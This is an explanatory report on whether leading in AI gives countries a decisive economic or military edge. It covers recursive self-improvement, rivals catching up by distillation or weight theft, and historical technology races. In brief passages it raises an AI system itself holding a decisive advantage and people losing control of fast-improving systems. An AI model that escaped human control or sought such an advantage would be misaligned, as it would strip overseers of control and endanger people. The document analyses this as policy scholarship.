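# Does leadership in AI bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and how does it affect governments' choice of foreign suppliers?

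## What do "leading in AI" and "decisive advantage" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the development of computer systems that do tasks people need thought to do, such as drafting a report or spotting a vehicle in a satellite image. Governments have funded AI research since the 1950s, but they began treating AI as a matter of national power much later, and urgently only after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Many officials now believe that the country that leads in AI will become and remain richer and militarily stronger than its rivals. Because of this belief, they restrict what their own companies may sell abroad and shut some foreign suppliers out of their markets.

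The belief is hard to test as it stands, because "leading" can mean half a dozen different things and "advantage" nearly as many.

### Layers of leadership

AI runs on chips, specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and compute is the processing capacity this provides for training and running AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by training it on large amounts of data. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep the parameters secret and sell access over the internet. A developer can also publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without the developer. A country can lead in chips, compute, models or the use of AI in its civilian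 economy or armed forces without leading in the rest.

The American company Nvidia dominates the world chip market, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. But Nvidia only designs its processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and Nvidia also relies heavily on China, which dominates the market for critical minerals and other inputs. Washington and Beijing both use their control of these chokepoints as leverage, often through export controls, which forbid selling or transferring a technology to foreigners without a licence.

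The gap is widest in compute. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in a speech in Vienna on 14 September 2026 that the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's AI compute and Europe 5 percent (ECB, *A new age of capital*, 2026; as reported by Stan, *Lagarde*, The Next Web, 2026). That leaves 20 percent for China and everyone else. These shares are based on where the machines are located, not who owns them. A data centre in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi may well belong to an American company, so American control of compute probably exceeds 75 percent.

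Lagarde compared countries on models by counting them. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*, an account of the same speech. The American lead looks much smaller here than it does in compute, but a count gives the best model the same weight as one that only just makes the list, so a country could score well without a single model at the frontier. CFR puts the United States ahead at the frontier, with Chinese developers behind by a gap that analysts usually measure in months. The strongest open-weight models in 2026, however, come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

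Ranking countries by how much their economies use AI gives a different order again. Microsoft estimates that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates, and the United States came 24th. This figure also needs care, because it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as one who uses it for half of her job. An ECB survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, which CFR also cites, did measure intensity and found that 27 percent did not yet use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. Even heavy use does not guarantee higher productivity. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity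 statistics.

No figure for military use is good enough to compare with these. Armed forces keep many of their systems secret, and even a complete list of their purchases would not show how well they fight with what they bought.

The lead in the inputs behind the layers is also split between China and the United States. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres consume a lot of it. The United States leads in private AI investment, with more than $109 billion in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. CFR cautions against relying too heavily on this comparison, because the Chinese state funds a good deal that private investors fund in America. It estimates Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together at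 $900 billion over a decade.

Analysts disagree about which layer matters most. The political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks success will depend as much on people, governance and opportunity as on the machines, whereas much American thinking assumes that national advantage comes from mastering the technology itself, from chips up to models, according to *A New Age of Nations* (2026), the notice of a talk he gave at RAND, an American research organisation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a contest in several events rather than a sprint, and treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy. CFR argues on economic grounds that the United States and China lead the race to build frontier models but will not necessarily gain the most from them, because a country that lags in research can still adopt AI quickly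 if it has the electricity, the connections and businesses that want to use it. The frontier still matters, but a government that says "we lead in AI" is making a claim about only one or two layers, usually those where it is ahead.

### Decisive advantage

At the extreme, a lead in AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first set out the idea in full in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His threshold, as quoted in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), is an advantage sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had in mind machines far more intelligent than people, and the holder could be a state, a company or the AI system itself. A country could be the strongest in the world and still not meet this threshold,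 because others might be able to resist it, alone or together.

In a RAND report published in February 2026, Tobias Sytsma proposed a second concept, decisive economic advantage, which is a situation in which an economic lead widens by itself until the follower can no longer contest it. The leading country earns more because its AI is better or more widely used. It spends part of the extra income on chips and data centres, and it improves its systems by learning from their use. This widens the gap and leaves the follower with relatively less to invest. The advantage is decisive once nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in the time that matters to the two governments, barring a large outside shock.

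Bostrom's term refers to how large an advantage is, while Sytsma's refers to whether it is growing. By Sytsma's definition, a small lead could already be decisive if the feedback behind it is strong enough, while an enormous lead that shrinks every year would not be. Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage, and in his model such a lead can either become decisive or shrink, depending on the assumptions. He also separates the capacity for dominance from the intent to use it, so a country could have a decisive economic advantage and use it only to grow richer.

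One condition can hold without the other. A decisive economic advantage might follow from a strategic one, or it might build up from a modest start without a dramatic breakthrough. A state whose economy has fallen hopelessly behind still has an army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, so it may be able to refuse the leader's orders.

### Four claims in one

Speeches about the AI race tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

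- **Being first** is a matter of dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT before any competitor had a product like it in wide use, and nothing that happens later will change that.
- **Being ahead** is a comparison at one moment, and it needs a measure: compute, model quality, the share of people who use AI. The answer can change with the measure, as the layers above do.
- **Being ahead durably** is a forecast. It depends on how fast rivals learn, copy and invest, so no snapshot of the present can establish it, however large the gap.
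- **Being able to compel others** is a relation between states. The leader must be able to hurt or deprive a rival badly enough that the rival does what it would otherwise refuse to do, and the rival must lack a good enough answer. Much of what decides this has nothing to do with AI, such as allies, minerals and weapons.

The Netherlands has got far down this list without reaching the end. The Dutch company ASML was the first to sell machines that print the patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and makers of the most advanced chips need them. More than a decade later, no competitor sells one. So the Netherlands was first, is ahead, and has stayed ahead for years in a technology that nearly all frontier AI depends on. Yet nobody thinks it can dictate terms to the United States or China. If anything, it has come under pressure itself. The United States pressed the Dutch government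 to keep these machines out of China, and the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019.

The Dutch position does carry some power. CFR expects that certain countries will gain little from AI overall and still hold leverage because they dominate one input that nobody can replace. But withholding a machine is a more limited power than imposing one's will. It works only on those who need the machine, for as long as they need it, and it invites them to retaliate with whatever they control. The Dutch example also shows why countries shouldn't be ranked by their models alone. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, has put European AI at "zero", according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *拉加德：欧洲再不支棱，小心被中美切断AI供应* (2026). That is harsh but understandable as a rough verdict on frontier models, though it is wrong about who depends on whom.

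### The belief in official documents

Governments do not usually separate the four claims in writing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Having the largest ecosystem is one way of being ahead, and the sentence moves directly from that to the benefits, without specifying how long the leader would keep them or what would stop others from sharing in them.

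The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in 2017, calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and a strategic technology, and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to CFR, the latest Chinese five-year plan increases investment in AI-related technology as part of a drive for self-reliance. A country may want to lead in AI to compel others, or to prevent others from compelling it. Both aims require much the same spending on chips and data centres, so a rival who looks only at the spending will find it hard to tell which aim the country has.

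European institutions state the link between technology and power more directly. In a speech published by the ECB, the speaker said that the balance between states once rested on military force, later on agreed rules, and now on "system power", the ability to manage the dependencies that shared infrastructures and technologies create. This comes closest to a claim about compulsion. It differs from the American version in that power comes from other people's need for a technology, and only indirectly from its quality.

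All of these documents are evidence of what officials believe, or at least want others to believe, but they are weak evidence that the belief is true. A government that wants money for data centres has a strong reason to describe a race, and a central bank that wants Europe to invest has a similar reason to warn of a threat.

### Leaders as suppliers

The belief that leading in AI brings a decisive advantage affects how governments choose suppliers, whether or not it is true. Few countries can build every layer of AI themselves, so most must buy some layers abroad, often from the country that leads in them. If an AI lead brings only good products, buying from the leader is ordinary trade that also benefits the buyer. But if it gives the leading country power to coerce others, each purchase may deepen a dependence that the seller's government can later exploit.

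In Vienna, Lagarde described the European version of this as "an awkward choice" between holding back on AI, which would sacrifice growth, and adopting it quickly, which would create dependence. Lagarde (2026), in *Panel remarks about the European economy*, described Europe as roughly twice as open to trade as the United States and counted more than 2,500 trade restrictions in the previous year. Because Europe has grown through open trade, it has more to lose when suppliers attach political conditions.

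For the seller's government, an export brings in revenue and may tie the customer to its technology, but it also gives away some of the capability that was supposed to provide the lead. The buyer's options depend heavily on which layer of the technology it needs. Compute and closed frontier models come mainly from American companies, and open-weight models come increasingly from Chinese ones. With only one notable model each from France and the United Kingdom, a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing seems to have few advanced alternatives.

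## Can a small lead in AI become a permanent one?

The American lead over China in frontier models is measured in months. In most industries, a lead that short would bring little more than a brief commercial advantage. Some people expect it to matter far more in AI, because AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems. Even a small lead might therefore grow.

### The argument in four premises

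*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gathers published statements of this view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine has four premises.

1. AI systems speed up AI research, so each generation helps to build the next one sooner.
2. The leader gains more from this than its rivals do, because it has the better systems to do the research with.
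3. Rivals cannot copy the results in time, either by their own work or by taking the leader's.
4. The leader turns the resulting gap into power over the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to asserting all four. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. He thought armed forces without the more capable AI would be hopelessly outclassed within years. But his claim about months depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research sharply accelerate progress.

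Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, is more guarded. He wrote in an essay on export controls that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic made a stronger claim about its own industry in a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles are only now beginning, so the prediction cannot yet be judged.

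Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe AI-driven AI research as a path to a "strategic monopoly". They compare a country that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Yet they do not recommend racing for it, although people who make this argument usually do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the three expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt and propose mutual deterrence instead.

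### AI that does AI research

There is plenty of evidence that AI speeds up the people who build it, and most of it comes from the builders themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects much of this evidence. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times, according to the April 2026 report accompanying its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

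None of these measures scientific progress, and counting lines of code is a particularly poor way to measure it. As recently as 2025, an influential study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. Anthropic's comparison of its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers is more informative. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

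Faster researchers do not make the whole field faster by the same factor, because research also needs chips and data, and because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the developers add no staff and no chips. It happens if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

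- the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ability) from a given increase in research effort. This is about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year;
- the increase in research effort that comes from one more unit of AI capability, which nobody has measured properly;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms. This is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

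The loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research about 15 percent more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent, well below the 15 percent needed. If their productivity only doubled, which is the top of METR's range, each point raised it by about 4 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way.

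That conclusion is less certain than the two percentages make it seem. The 9 percent is an average over the period, and the authors believe the figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. At tenfold, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average. However, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the threshold would rise if algorithms improved more slowly or research inputs grew faster. OpenAI's hundredfold figure may be a sign of such growth in inputs.

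A government can't tell from the speed of AI progress whether a small lead will become permanent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above one, each improvement causes further improvements that add up to more than the original. Progress can be rapid while the number is below one, for instance because companies are buying more chips. The number can also rise above one before anyone sees progress accelerate.

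Even a real acceleration in AI progress may be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and the gains would then stop until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. The compute needed for experiments may be a tighter limit. OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, so a laboratory that gained ten thousand AI researchers would still have to divide the same chips among them. When METR asked forecasters in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled amateur forecasters gave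 8 percent.

### What acceleration does to a gap of months

Suppose for now that the first premise is true. A lead of a few months might then matter a great deal more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With a four-month lead and a doubling every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same four-month lead makes it sixteen times as capable, even though the follower has not slowed down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns of this effect, saying that AI-driven research would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

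The formula also limits the argument, because the ratio stays the same as long as *d* does. Steady exponential progress, however fast, therefore never widens a small lead. The gap widens only if *d* falls, and it narrows again if the acceleration ends. The table follows a leader whose progress jumps from one doubling every four months to one every month, stays there for four months, and then drops back. The follower goes through the same spurt four months later.

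| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 6 | 23 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 | 2 |

After eight months the two are back where they started. The leader was far ahead for a time, but that ended without the follower doing anything clever. For the lead to last, the acceleration must continue, or the leader must stop the follower from going through the same acceleration.

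Ord gives a reason to doubt that AI progress would keep accelerating indefinitely as AI systems help to build better ones. In some economists' models, capability approaches infinity at a fixed date. This can happen only if the generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to help build a better one, shrinks towards zero. Training runs and experiments take physical time, so the generation time will stop shrinking at some point, and Ord expects the fastest phase of progress to end about then. He also thinks capability could by then be many orders of magnitude higher than when that phase began, so a great deal might still happen before it ends.

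The formula leaves out other things that matter at least as much:

- It gives both sides the same *d*. A leader that keeps its best models for its own research may have a shorter doubling time than a rival without them. A rival that can rent those models gets part of the benefit.
- It holds *L* fixed, although copying shortens a lead and export controls may lengthen it.
- It treats capability as a single quantity with a natural zero, like weight. No such scale exists. "Sixteen times as capable" could mean winning a war or finishing the same report slightly better.
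- It says nothing about compute, without which the follower may never have a spurt of its own.

The best support for the second premise is the American lead in compute. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's. Better algorithms have so far helped mostly in large training runs, so the country with more chips gains more from the same discovery. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. Once both countries have excellent algorithms, capability rises with the square of compute, and a tenfold advantage in chips becomes a hundredfold advantage in capability. But the same formula makes an intelligence explosion harder, because better algorithms add little until the leader has built the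 data centres to use them. If scale matters that much, the leader's position is safer but its acceleration is slower, so an argument that relies on both a sudden explosion and a protective lead in chips partly contradicts itself.

### Catching up by research, distillation and theft

So far, most of the evidence on the third premise suggests that followers are catching up. Abiri, a law professor who argues that governments gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

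These figures overstate how completely China had caught up. No model can score above 100 percent on an exam, so scores bunch together near the top even if one model is much better at things the exam leaves out. People voting on a chat site favor pleasant answers, which have little to do with research ability. A difference in scores also does not translate directly into a lead measured in months. Still, all three gaps narrowed in a year when American companies had far more money and chips than Chinese ones.

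A small lead in AI is hard to make permanent, mainly because the cost of matching an existing model falls very quickly. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models after spending a reported $6 million on training, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, and it used chips that American rules had already restricted. The $6 million covers only the final training run, which leaves out most of the work. If that run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as OpenAI's did, the whole effort used about $60 million of compute, before salaries. The American figure may need a similar correction, so catching up may still have cost much less than leading, but it did cost more than the headlines suggested.

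Followers also learn from people and publications. Developers openly released about two thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023, and 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, judged in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that open models were not far behind industry's.

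Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the same abilities. It can do this through an ordinary account, without breaking in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that a competitor had done this through paid access, and they cite the view that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, partly for this reason. But distillation works only if the leader is willing to sell access. The follower can copy only the model on sale, which may be months older than the one the leader uses internally. It also learns only how that model answers, not how to build its successor.

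A rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model. A model's parameters, or weights, are a file, and whoever copies the file has the whole model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, a company at level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought that reaching four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. They inferred that a huge lead is unlikely, since a capable state could always catch up by theft. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

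This objection is strong at today's pace of progress but weaker if AI improves much faster, which is the case the argument concerns. A stolen model lacks any improvements the leader makes after the theft. If the thief needs four months to get the model running and learn to improve it, and the leader's capability doubles every month in the meantime, the thief starts with a sixteenth of the leader's capability. To keep up, it would have to steal repeatedly from a leader that now knows about the theft. The thief also needs chips, because a country with a tenth of the leader's compute can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same AI researcher. Generous and colleagues suggest that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained people than on plentiful compute and energy, which nobody can steal over a network.

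The other reply to the sceptics is that a leading country could keep its advances secret. Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last for months, not decades, and he is probably right about the period he measured. But the leading companies were then selling access to nearly everything they made, and their staff changed jobs freely. A government that believed a lead in AI would reinforce itself would try to stop this. It could keep the best models inside a few guarded buildings and use AI to find weaknesses in its own security, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede. Generous and colleagues expect any country to hide a breakthrough that gave it a strategic advantage. Comparisons of public models would then show a small gap even as the real gap grew.

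But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that would have paid for chips, which slows the economic side of the feedback. Secrecy also takes time to arrange, and rivals can see some signs of it. On balance, the third premise looks false for the industry as it has worked so far. It could become true if progress became several times faster and the leader already had strict secrecy in place, but no country has yet achieved that combination.

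### From a gap to power over others

The fourth premise requires a large gap in the areas that matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. They argue that dominance more plausibly takes a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas supporters of racing often write as if there were one level that lets a country dominate everyone a level below. A country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that has only today's systems but fail to overwhelm one that is a single level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country can quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. A country with a better drone design must still manufacture the drones in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

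The gap may also be uneven across fields. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in work that a computer can check by itself, such as programming and mathematics, while fields where results are harder to check lag. A leader could then be years ahead at finding software flaws but barely ahead at building ships. That might be enough for a devastating cyberattack, but it would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

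A faster intelligence explosion widens the leader's advantage but leaves less time to check whether each new system does what its makers intend, and a government must control its own AI to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that an intelligence explosion raises the risk that people lose control of the systems altogether, leaving no state with the advantage. Amadori and colleagues write that the belief that operators can keep such systems under control is central to the dominance doctrine. Those who reject this belief expect human extinction or permanent subjugation.

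If the leader does keep control, it still has to act while its advantage lasts. Some supporters of the doctrine imagine the leader forcing all other countries to end their AI programmes, by threat or by attack. Aschenbrenner would rather offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States had won. The United States would share the benefits and not interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on who may build such systems. The doubling times only create the opportunity, and the lead becomes permanent through coercion or a treaty. However, the rival can make the same calculations and may decide to act while the gap is still small.

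## What did earlier technology races give the countries that led them?

The United States once held the kind of lead that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect from AI. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For most of its four-year monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States had few bombs and limited means of delivering them. According to declassified American government figures, it had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team needed about two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. The Soviet Union had by far the larger army in Europe, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

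In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. President Truman responded by moving B-29 bombers to Britain. This was an implied nuclear threat, because a B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima, although none of the aircraft he sent could carry an atomic bomb. American and British planes supplied the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may well have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, which would have been easy, but it did not stop him from starting the blockade. Nor did it prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or persuade Moscow to accept the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The American monopoly on atomic weapons probably helped the United States protect what it had, but there is little sign that it could make the Soviet Union give anything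 up.

A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb. Truman never tried it. The American stockpile was too small to defeat such a large country quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. He also thought he had more time than he did, because the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

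A lead in AI could be worth more than a lead in atomic bombs, but it is easier to lose to theft. A few bombs are enough to protect a country because each can destroy a city, so the Soviet Union had much of what it needed long before it matched the American stockpile. Nobody knows whether the second-best AI would protect its owner in the same way. AI can also earn revenue and help design better AI, while atomic bombs did neither for their owners. However, even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, whereas a country that steals an AI model can run it on existing chips.

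### HMS Dreadnought and the German response

In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and a main battery made up entirely of big, long-range guns. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, *International Security*, 2019) credits it with the firepower of two or three older battleships. It immediately made all older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of them than any other country. Sandhaus therefore argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the ship wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to compete.

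Germany had been building a battle fleet since its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) attributes the buildup to a desire to make the empire a viable world power. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and although its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, it kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, partly because Admiral Tirpitz feared that more expensive ships would lose him support at home. Gilli and Gilli find that Germany still caught up within three to five years. The steelmaker Krupp used its expertise to make six-inch armour plate that was about as good as eight inches of British steel, and German chemists improved the propellant for the guns. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

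Britain kept control of the sea after losing its technical lead because it built more ships. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that Germany was assembling materials in November 1908 for battleships it was not due to start until the following April. The British government was alarmed and eventually ordered eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships at Jutland to Germany's 16, and it blockaded Germany until the end of the war.

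So Britain's shipyards and money gave it a longer-lasting advantage than its better design, which gave it a few years at most. Britain's lead in ships is closer to the American lead in compute than to the lead in models. The comparison is loose, though, because a battleship took two years or more to build and rivals could count the hulls, while a company can copy a model onto another thousand chips in an afternoon without outsiders noticing. Battleships also had few uses beyond fighting or intimidating other navies.

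### Japan in the 1980s

Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and by 1988 they had about half of the world's semiconductor sales. Americans feared that Japan would become the leading economic power, and in 1986 Washington pressed it into an agreement to open its chip market and stop selling chips below cost. Japan's lead in chips lasted less than a decade. By the mid-1990s American companies were ahead again in chips as a whole, and South Korea's Samsung had overtaken the Japanese in memory. Japan kept some profitable industries, but its economy never overtook that of the United States.

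Unlike a memory chip, frontier AI can do other work for its buyers, including designing chips. Japan was also an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence and much of its export market, so it had good reasons to give way in a trade dispute, while China has far fewer.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Many political scientists would have expected Japan to win. In the standard account, a technological revolution creates a handful of new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors. The country that dominates innovation in them earns something like monopoly profits and overtakes the others. A government that believes this will support the industries it expects to become leading sectors and try to stop their secrets from leaking.

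Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that a country's advantage depends on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, gains uses across most of the economy, and becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it, but all of this takes time. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor in 1890 gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor in each machine and rearranged the whole factory. By then, the inventor's country had lost its head start because other countries also knew how to make motors. Countries differed more in how many ordinary engineers could fit the technology to a particular mill or bank.

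Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions.

| Industrial revolution | Prominent new industries | Technology that spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Textiles, steam engines | Mechanised production | Britain became the leading economy |
| Second | Chemicals, electrical goods | Machine tools, interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain; Germany did not gain the productivity lead |
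| Third | Consumer electronics, memory chips | Computers | The United States stayed ahead of Japan |

Ding attributes all three outcomes to skill infrastructure, meaning the schools and associations that give many people the relevant engineering knowledge. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany had the more brilliant chemists in the late nineteenth century, but American companies applied basic chemical processes across many more industries. In the 1980s, American universities taught computer science on a larger scale, and computers changed American services more deeply than Japanese ones, with the productivity boom coming in the 1990s. Ding also compares training in software engineering with the spread of computers in a wider set of countries, so his evidence is not limited to great powers.

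Ding's theory favours the United States in AI. China does well on research spending, publications and patents, the measures used by people who focus on leading sectors. Ding puts more weight on software training and on how many businesses use digital technology, where he finds China behind. The book concludes that the United States is currently "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". Ding's *Research* web page summarises a 2023 article in which he wrote that China was far from being a science and technology superpower. He accuses American policymakers of fixating on leaks to China. He warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink the pool of AI engineers on which the American advantage depends.

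*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book for the journal Asia Policy, along with his reply. The reviewers all find his history valuable but are less sure that anyone can use his theory before the outcome is known. Drezner points out that the theory helps only if a government can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see a similar gap in the account of skills. They note that Ding does not specify which arrangements work, so a reader may call a country's training effective because its technology spread.

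Ding answers that researchers can spot a general-purpose technology early by counting how many different fields appear among the patents that use its vocabulary. He concedes that he has not specified the best training system, because it has varied from evening lectures to university degrees, and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt faster. This answers only half of the criticism. Patents can help to show that AI is general-purpose, but few people doubt that. Ding's forecast about the United States and China depends on whose schools suit AI best, which patents can't show.

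David Kang has a simpler explanation for Japan, which is that it was too small. He gives Japan 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States 350 million, so Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. The American population was actually about 250 million in 1990, and Ding rightly says that Japan had about half as many people. Ding adds that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of the American level and its whole economy 71 percent. Those two figures cannot come from the same measure, because if half as many people each produce 85 percent as much, the total is about 42 percent. The 71 percent figure presumably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong.

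On the lower figure, Kang's point about size still largely holds. Japan would have needed twice the American income per head to have the larger economy, and no plausible spread of computers would have raised it that far. Ding may still be right that the United States used computers better and that its productivity benefited. But the Japanese case, which Wei and Solingen consider one of his best, is then weaker evidence that diffusion decides which country ends up ahead.

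It matters for China because China has four times the American population, so its economy could overtake America's with a quarter of the income per head. Kang also uses one of Ding's own figures to argue that China does not seem bad at absorbing technology. About 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher efficiency rather than from more workers and machines. Ding replies that population is a poor measure of power, because a state must spend heavily on looking after its people, and that China's economy is still only about 65 percent the size of the American one. Adjusted for local prices, however, China's economy is already larger.

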